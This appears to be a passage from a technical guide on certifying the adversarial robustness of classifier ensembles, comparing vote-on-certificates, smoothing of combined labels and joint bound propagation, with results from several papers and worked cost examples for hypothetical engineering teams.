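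If the ensemble issues certificates, the tester should search around certified inputs for a different label, as the attack on cascades does. The tester can also look for two certified inputs that have different labels and are no more than 2ε apart. The point halfway between them is within ε of both and would need both labels, so at least one of the certificates is false.

An ERA below the claimed CRA also proves that something is wrong, provided both figures come from the same inputs, radius and model versions. The engineer should withdraw the certificates until they find the cause. Certificates from randomized smoothing are a partial exception because a small share of them may be false by design, so the tester should check whether the failures exceed the stated rate.

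Results should also state the query budget, because a failed attack means little if it stopped after 100 attempts. The tester should report the success rate at several budgets, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries per input, and say whether the attacker saw scores or only labels. Randomness in the answers is a weak defence because, as *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* points out, an attacker with a larger budget can average it out. A test with 100 photographs, 10,000 queries per photograph and three ensemble members takes 3 million calls, which cost $3,000 at a tenth of a cent each.

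Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 photographs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. With 1,000 photographs it is about 3 points, which is still larger than the gain Devvrit and colleagues found.

Testing the ensemble and its best member on the same photographs gives a more precise comparison, because only the photographs where their results differ affect the outcome. If, out of 1,000 photographs, only the ensemble withstands the attack on 60 and only the best member withstands it on 35, the ensemble is ahead by 2.5 percentage points. The margin of error is about 1.9 points, so the gain is probably real but could be well under one point.

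## Choosing between query access and white-box certification

An engineer who has every member's weights can analyse the whole ensemble as a single network. This can certify inputs that no vote on the members' separate certificates could. But customers of hosted models don't have the weights, and the analysis becomes impractical as networks grow.

### A robust majority without a single certificate

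Suppose each input is a single number, the correct label is always panda and the radius is 1. Each of three members returns gibbon on one short stretch and panda everywhere else:

| Member | Returns gibbon only from | Distance from 0 to its nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −0.9 to −0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 |

At 0, all three members return panda, but each makes an error less than 1 away, so none can certify the label. The stretches where they err don't overlap, so at least two members return panda at every point, and the majority is locally robust at 0.

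A single-query rule receives (panda, 0) from all three members. It would receive the same answers from a second ensemble whose three members all return gibbon between 0.3 and 0.5. An attacker could then move the input to 0.4, and a rule that follows unanimous members would change its label to gibbon. Since the rule receives the same answers from both ensembles, if it certifies the first at 0, it must also certify the second, for which the certificate is false.

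The formal definition lets an engineer tailor the rule to particular members, but this rarely helps. Suppose the three members in the table also share an error between 100.3 and 100.5. They return the same answers at 0 and at 100, so one row of the lookup table covers both inputs, and a certificate in that row would be true at 0 but false at 100.

### Certifying the members as one network

Certifying the first ensemble requires checking whether its members' errors overlap. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, do this with an ordinary certifier for single networks. They place the members' layers side by side, so that two layers of 100 neurons become one layer of 200, with zero weights between neurons from different members. A final layer averages the members' scores, which makes the ensemble one larger network that the certifier can check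 without modification.

Joint analysis helps because a change that harms one member may help another. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) combines linear limits on each member's lead, which is the correct label's score minus a rival's. Suppose an attacker can change two input values by amounts a and b, each between −0.5 and 0.5, and bound propagation gives these limits:

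- Member 1's lead is at least 1 + 3a + b.
- Member 2's lead is at least 1 − 3a + b.

In the worst case each limit falls to −1, so neither member can certify the label. The average of the two limits is 1 + b, which never falls below 0.5, so the average of the two members is robust.

Equal weights work perfectly in this example because it is symmetrical. They may cancel very little in an ensemble with only a few real networks, so the 2019 method learns the weights. It first puts the networks' leads on a common scale, because multiplying a network's scores by ten makes its lead ten times as large without making the network more robust.

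These certificates apply to the averaged scores, but Jonas and Evans prove that they also protect an ensemble that answers only when all its members agree. If the correct label has a higher average score than another label on some input, at least one member must also score it higher, so the members can't all return the other label. An attacker may still make the ensemble reject the input.

The same argument can certify a vote of three, although Jonas and Evans don't take this step. If the average of every pair is robust, no two members return the same wrong label, so with only two classes the majority is always right. In the number-line example, suppose each member gives panda a score of 0.8 where it is right and 0.3 where it is wrong. No pair's average falls below 0.55, so an exact certifier could certify all three pairs. If the scores were 0.6 and 0, a pair's average could drop to 0.3 and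 the method would fail, even though the vote would be just as robust.

Jonas and Evans tested ensembles on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. They trained each member to resist attacks on only some of the ten digits.

| Ensemble | Rule | CRA | Errors on ordinary digits | Ordinary digits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network for all digits | – | 72.7% | 5.0% | – |
| Two members, five digits each | Unanimity | 77.3% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
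| Two members, five digits each | Average | 78.1% | 3.0% | – |
| Five members, two digits each | Unanimity | 84.1% | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| Five members, two digits each | Average | 85.3% | 1.7% | – |
| Ten members, one digit each | Unanimity | 85.4% | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Ten members, one digit each | Average | 85.6% | 1.5% | – |

Certifying each member of a five-member majority vote separately worked for almost no digits. A majority needs three certificates for the same digit, and the member trained on 0 and 5, for instance, was certified on only 16.7% of the test set.

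Under a unanimity rule, one member's certificate is enough. If a member certifies "panda" at x, it returns "panda" throughout the ball around x, so the members cannot all agree on another label there. Five members that each certify a different 16.7% of the digits would cover 83.5%, close to the reported 84.1%. The unanimity figures therefore probably come from separate certificates, and joint certification added only about one percentage point.

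An engineer who can tolerate rejected inputs may therefore get most of the benefit without seeing any weights. If an ensemble answers only when its members all agree, one certifiable member can protect it, even if the others are hosted models that nobody can inspect. That member's certificates remain valid when the vendors update the other models.

The single network in this experiment was a weak starting point. The best single network that Mangal and colleagues trained for the same dataset and radius had a CRA of 95.61%, ten points above the best ensemble here.

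### Smoothing the ensemble instead of its members

Randomized smoothing can also treat the ensemble as one model. The engineer combines the members' answers to each noisy copy into one label, then counts the labels across all the copies. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) call this ensemble-before-smoothing in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*. SWEEN, a method from 2020, does it with a weighted average of the members' scores.

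Suppose three members each label 70% of the noisy copies correctly and err independently, with noise of σ = 0.5. If each member is smoothed separately, it can certify an ℓ2 radius of at most 0.26, and a vote on the three certificates has the same limit. The majority label is correct on 78.4% of the copies, so smoothing the majority vote can certify a radius of up to 0.39 with the same number of calls. If the members all fail on the same copies, the limit stays at 0.26.

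This method needs no weights and can work with labels alone, so a customer of hosted models can use it.

The engineer must send the same noisy copy of the input to every member. If each of three members gets its own noise, the attacker's change appears three times in the combined input, which makes it √3 times as long. The usual proof then guarantees a radius only 58% as large as it would with shared noise.

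### Training members to differ

Yang and colleagues also worked out what makes an averaged ensemble robust. Let M be the members' average lead over some rival at x, and let G be the average of the leads' gradients. Let β be a limit on how fast the gradient of any member's score can change as the input moves. The ensemble is certainly robust within an ℓ2 distance r if, for every rival,

‖G‖ ≤ M/r − βr,

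and it can be robust only if, for every rival,

‖G‖ ≤ M/r + βr.

Moving the input by r can lower the lead by about r·‖G‖, and the curvature of the scores can add or subtract up to βr². The lead must therefore be greater than r·‖G‖ + βr² to guarantee that the prediction doesn't change.

Suppose M is 0.6, r is 0.5 and β is 0.2. The ensemble is robust if ‖G‖ is at most 1.1 and not robust if it is above 1.3. Take two members whose gradients both have length 1.5. If the gradients point the same way, their average has length 1.5 and an attack will succeed, but if they are at right angles, the average has length 1.06 and no attack can succeed. An ensemble is therefore more robust when its leads are larger or its members' gradients point in different directions.

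The theorem is more useful for designing members than for certifying them. Ordinary networks have a very large β. Smoothing their scores limits β to 2/σ², but this is still 8 when σ is 0.5. Since a lead can't exceed 1, the first condition then can't hold for a radius above about 0.35. Yang and colleagues therefore certify their ensembles by the usual method of counting labels on noisy copies.

Their training method, Diversity-Regularized Training, adds two penalties. The first is large when two members' gradients add up to a long vector, and the second when the two members' leads are small. Both penalties apply only when both members label the noisy photograph correctly. The table gives the CRA on CIFAR-10 of ResNet-110 networks that were all trained partly on adversarial examples.

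| ℓ2 radius | One network | Average of three | Average of three trained to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54.4% | 57.8% | 60.2% |
| 1.0 | 34.8% | 36.2% | 39.5% |
| 1.5 | 21.9% | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| 2.0 | 15.7% | 16.0% | 20.3% |

Averaging alone added between 0.3 and 3.4 percentage points, and the special training added another 2.4 to 6.1.

The results on ImageNet were more mixed. The special training raised the ensemble's CRA from 28.2% to 30.4% at a radius of 2.0, but lowered it from 50.2% to 46.6% at 0.5. A single network trained by another method, MACER, reached 57.0% at 0.5, higher than any of the ensembles.

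Yang and colleagues describe their method as lightweight. *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) disputes this, because the method takes fully trained networks and trains them for about as long again, for example 150 more passes through CIFAR-10 after the first 150. The method also needs more memory. Both descriptions may be fair, since Yang and colleagues compared their method with adversarial training, which is also slow. Only someone who can train the ensemble's members can use the method.

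### When averaging weakens robust members

*Certifying Ensembles* (Petrov, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) found that an average of robust models need not be robust. For example, one member might give panda a score of 1 and gibbon 0, while another gives panda 0 and gibbon 1. Each favours its label by the largest possible margin and may be very robust, but their average is an exact tie, so the slightest change to the input can decide the label.

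The analysis refines the Lipschitz limit K, which bounds how fast the scores can change in any direction. An S-Lipschitz certifier replaces K with S, the set of all gradients the function can have, so its limit can vary with direction. Suppose a model's lead is 1 and can fall by at most 2 per unit when the input moves left but only 0.5 per unit when it moves right. An ordinary Lipschitz certifier allows a move of 0.5 either way, while an S-Lipschitz certifier allows 0.5 to the left and 2 to the right.

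For members that are equally sensitive to changes, the lead over the runner-up decides everything:

- If the members agree on both the top label and the runner-up, the ensemble's lead is a weighted average of theirs, so it can't exceed the best member's.
- If they agree on the top label but have different runners-up, the ensemble's lead can exceed every member's. Scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for panda, gibbon and bear give a lead of 0.1, and so do scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The average is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, a lead of 0.25.
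- If they disagree on the top label, some choice of weights always reduces the lead to zero.

Petrov and colleagues also proved a limit on the gain. If the best member's lead is g and there are K classes (a different K from the Lipschitz limit), the ensemble's lead is at most

g + (1 − g)/2 − (1 − g)/(2(K − 1)).

With ten classes, a best lead of 0.1 could rise to 0.5, but a best lead of 0.9 could rise only to about 0.94. With two classes, there is no gain. Averaging therefore helps most when the members aren't robust. Every trained ensemble that Petrov and colleagues tested had smaller certificates than its individual members on more than half of the inputs.

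This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues, whose smoothed averages had a higher CRA than single networks in nearly every comparison. The results differ because the papers use different certificates. Petrov and colleagues infer the ensemble's robustness from each member's sensitivity and lead. Their method assumes that any possible gradient of one member can coincide with any possible gradient of another, even if the two never occur at the same input. Counting the ensemble's labels on noisy copies of the input avoids that assumption, and joint bound propagation can partly avoid it. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of methods might certify more.

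An engineer who averages scores should look for ensemble members that agree on the top label but have different runners-up. Under this analysis, such an ensemble is at least as robust as its least robust member, but it can't be more accurate than its members on those inputs because they already agree on the label.

### What ignorance of the members costs

Mohgaonkar and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how much weaker black-box certificates are, although their work covers corrupted training labels, not altered inputs. A black-box certificate has to assume that one corrupted label can change a member's vote, so it can certify ten unanimous members against at most five corrupted labels. When Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculated how many labels it would take to change each member, they found that a ten-member ensemble on CIFAR-10 withstood a median of 219 corrupted labels across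 the photographs it classified correctly, more than 40 times the black-box maximum. On MNIST, 12 members withstood 356, compared with a black-box maximum of six.

If it took 40 corrupted labels to change any one member, an attacker would need 200 to change five members or 240 to change six.

The gap depends on how robust the members are. Mohgaonkar and colleagues obtained these figures with strong regularization, a training penalty that limits the influence of a few labels. With weak regularization, a few labels really could change a member, so white-box access gained little. The gap also closed as they divided the data among more members. With 1,000 members on CIFAR-10, each trained on about 50 photographs, the median fell to 173.

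In some tests, a single model trained on all the data did better than any ensemble. On the task of distinguishing a handwritten 1 from a 7, the single model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a number of corrupted labels where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero.

The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, although a smaller test with ordinary linear networks also showed a large improvement. None of these ratios applies to altered inputs. The closest result for altered inputs is Jonas and Evans's test with five members, where separate certificates supported almost no majority votes but the joint average had a CRA of 85.3%. However, that comparison also changes the combining rule, from majority voting to averaging.

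### Ensemble certification in 2025 and 2026

CEAR, the smoothed ensemble of Sadig and colleagues, needs its members' class probabilities at prediction time but not their weights. It also depends on how its members were trained, so a customer can't apply the full method to models that are already trained.

CEAR can combine its members' answers using the geometric median instead of the weighted average described earlier. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the members' answers, and one very wrong member can't move it far. The median did better at small radii and the weighted average at large ones. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, with noise of σ = 0.25, the best version of CEAR had a CRA of 51%, compared with 46% for SWEEN and 37% for a single network. Because the ensembles had five members, they took about five times as long to run as the single network.

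These gains are similar in size to older ones. At a radius of 1.0, with the best noise level for each method, CEAR reached 25% and SWEEN 20%. At the same radius, a plain average of three networks trained only on noisy photographs had reached 29.2% in earlier work, and Yang and colleagues' special training raised that to 34.2%. The absolute figures come from different experiments and aren't directly comparable.

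Sadig and colleagues also report that attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03 succeeded on 46% of photographs against CEAR and 96.56% against a single network. But they aimed each attack at one member of the ensemble at a time, and an attack on the combined answer would probably succeed more often.

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, from 2025, needs much more access. Its voters are copies of one network with small random changes to the weights, so whoever runs the vote must hold those weights. The training penalty that enlarges the certified radius adds only 3.3% to training time on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on ImageNet. Certifying each photograph took 10,000 random samples on both datasets.

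Its radius formula is also rather conservative. With σ = 0.5, if 90% of the samples give one label and 10% another, the formula certifies a radius of about 0.51. Cohen and colleagues' formula gives 0.64 for the same shares. It should apply here too, because it allows the model being smoothed to be randomised.

### How large a network anyone can certify

Exact verification is the most precise white-box method and the hardest to scale. Jonas and Evans tried it on an ensemble that averaged two very small digit classifiers, one with two layers and one with three. The solver sometimes exceeded the limit of 240 seconds per digit on the combined network. They also found robust networks harder to verify than fragile ones.

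Verifying an ensemble's members together has a much larger worst case than verifying them separately. If 50 neurons in each of three members could be either on or off, separate verification involves at most 3 × 2⁵⁰ cases, while joint verification could involve 2¹⁵⁰. Modern solvers discard most cases in groups, but in joint verification they start from a far larger total.

Approximate methods handle larger networks, especially ones designed for certification. Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz networks can reach a billion parameters or more because their architecture limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes, so certifying an input takes little more computation than one ordinary run. Nobody can add this property to a finished model from outside.

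Deployed language models are often much larger. DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can download, has 671 billion parameters, and the leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their best models. Even with the weights of three such models, a customer would have no practical way to certify them together.

Access to the weights doesn't guarantee a higher CRA either. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues' best network certifies 41.2% of images correctly at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Carlini and colleagues' smoothing method, which needs only labels from the classifier, reaches 71.1% at the larger radius of 0.5. Their method is also well ahead of Yang and colleagues' ensembles at 0.5, but at 3.0 it reaches only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the ensembles.

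White-box networks do better on small photographs at small radii. Hu and colleagues' network reaches a CRA of 81.7% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. Its guarantee doesn't depend on random samples, and each certificate takes one run of the network instead of thousands.

### The approaches compared

| | Vote on members' certificates | Smoothing the combined labels | Joint bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
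| Access | Each member's label and certificate at x | Each member's labels at many noisy copies | Every member's weights and architecture |
| Tightness | Misses robustness that depends on members failing at different points | Benefits when members fail on different noisy copies | Can use cancellation between members, but its approximations worsen in large networks |
| Guarantee | Certain, if every member's certifier is sound | Holds with a stated probability, for the smoothed ensemble | Certain, apart from bugs and rounding |
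| Queries per member and input | 1 | From about 200 to 100,000 | 1, plus the certifier's computation |
| Mixing model families | Yes, if each can certify itself | Yes | Only families that the certifier supports |
| Replacing a member | No new proof, but CRA needs measuring again | No new proof, but CRA needs measuring again | Rebuild the joint network and certify its inputs again |

Engineers can also combine these methods. A smoothed group of hosted models could be one member of a vote whose other members have their own certificates, as long as all the certificates cover the same ball. The vote's guarantee is then subject to the smoothed group's chance of error.

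### A decision procedure for two teams

These steps usually settle the choice:

1. Choose the norm and radius from the attacks that matter, and decide whether the system may reject inputs.
2. Measure the best single member, because an ensemble has to improve on it.
3. Attack the combined model. No sound certifier can give it a CRA above its ERA, so if that ERA is barely above the best member's CRA, there is little to gain.
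4. If the team has all the weights and the networks are small, try joint certification. If it has only labels, smooth the combined labels, provided it can pay for the queries.
5. Compare the result with the best member on the same inputs, and keep the ensemble only if the gain is larger than the margin of error.

A hypothetical team owns three small networks that sort low-resolution photographs of machine parts into ten categories. (The measurements in this example and the next are invented.) The team is worried about ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255. Its machine must act on every photograph, so the team can't use unanimity with rejection. The best member has a CRA of 52%. The ensemble has an ERA of 63% under an attack on the averaged scores, so joint certification could add at most 11 points.

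A vote on the members' own certificates reaches 49%, so the team runs bound propagation through all three networks together and gets 57%. Out of 1,000 photographs, the joint method correctly certifies 80 that the best member doesn't, and the best member correctly certifies 30 that the joint method doesn't. This is a gain of 5 points over the best member, with a margin of error of about 2.

The ensemble has passed the test, but the team should still train one network by a recent method before deploying the ensemble. *Certified Training* reported a CRA of 62.8% for a single network on CIFAR-10 at this radius. If the team can come close to that on its own photographs, it can run that one network instead of the ensemble's three.

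Suppose an insurer rents three hosted models to judge photographs of damaged cars. The models return only labels, and each call costs a tenth of a cent. The insurer has no certificates to count and no weights to analyse, so smoothing is the only way to get a guarantee for them. It wants to certify an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, using noise with σ = 0.5.

The insurer starts with a trial of 100 photographs, sending the same 100 denoised copies of each to all three models. This takes 30,000 calls and costs $30. The insurer records every label, so it can calculate the results for each model alone and for the majority vote without further queries.

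Suppose each model is right on 84% of the copies of a typical photograph. The radius requires 84.1%, so no single model could certify it, however many copies the insurer sent. If the models' errors were independent, their majority vote would be right on 93% of the copies, or 186 out of 200, which is enough for a certificate with a 0.1% chance of error. Identifying the label takes another 100 copies, so each photograph needs 900 calls and costs 90 cents. If the models mostly fail on the same copies, the $30 trial will show this, and the insurer can stop there.

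The insurer might smooth only the photographs for large claims. If there are 100 of these a day, certification costs $90 a day. But the insurer must choose them by the size of the claim, not by anything in the photograph. If one model first screened the photographs to decide which to smooth, an attacker could alter a photograph to change that decision, as with a cascade.

Before paying for certificates, the insurer should check what the radius covers. On a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows a change of only about a third of a step in every colour value. Zhao and colleagues' attack on commercial models, at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, can move such a photograph by an ℓ2 distance of about 24. A valid certificate at radius 0.5 would give no protection against that attack, and nobody can currently certify these models at anywhere near a distance of 24. The insurer would probably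 do better to test the vote at ℓ∞ radii from 4/255 to 16/255 and have a person review every disagreement on a large claim than to buy the certificates.
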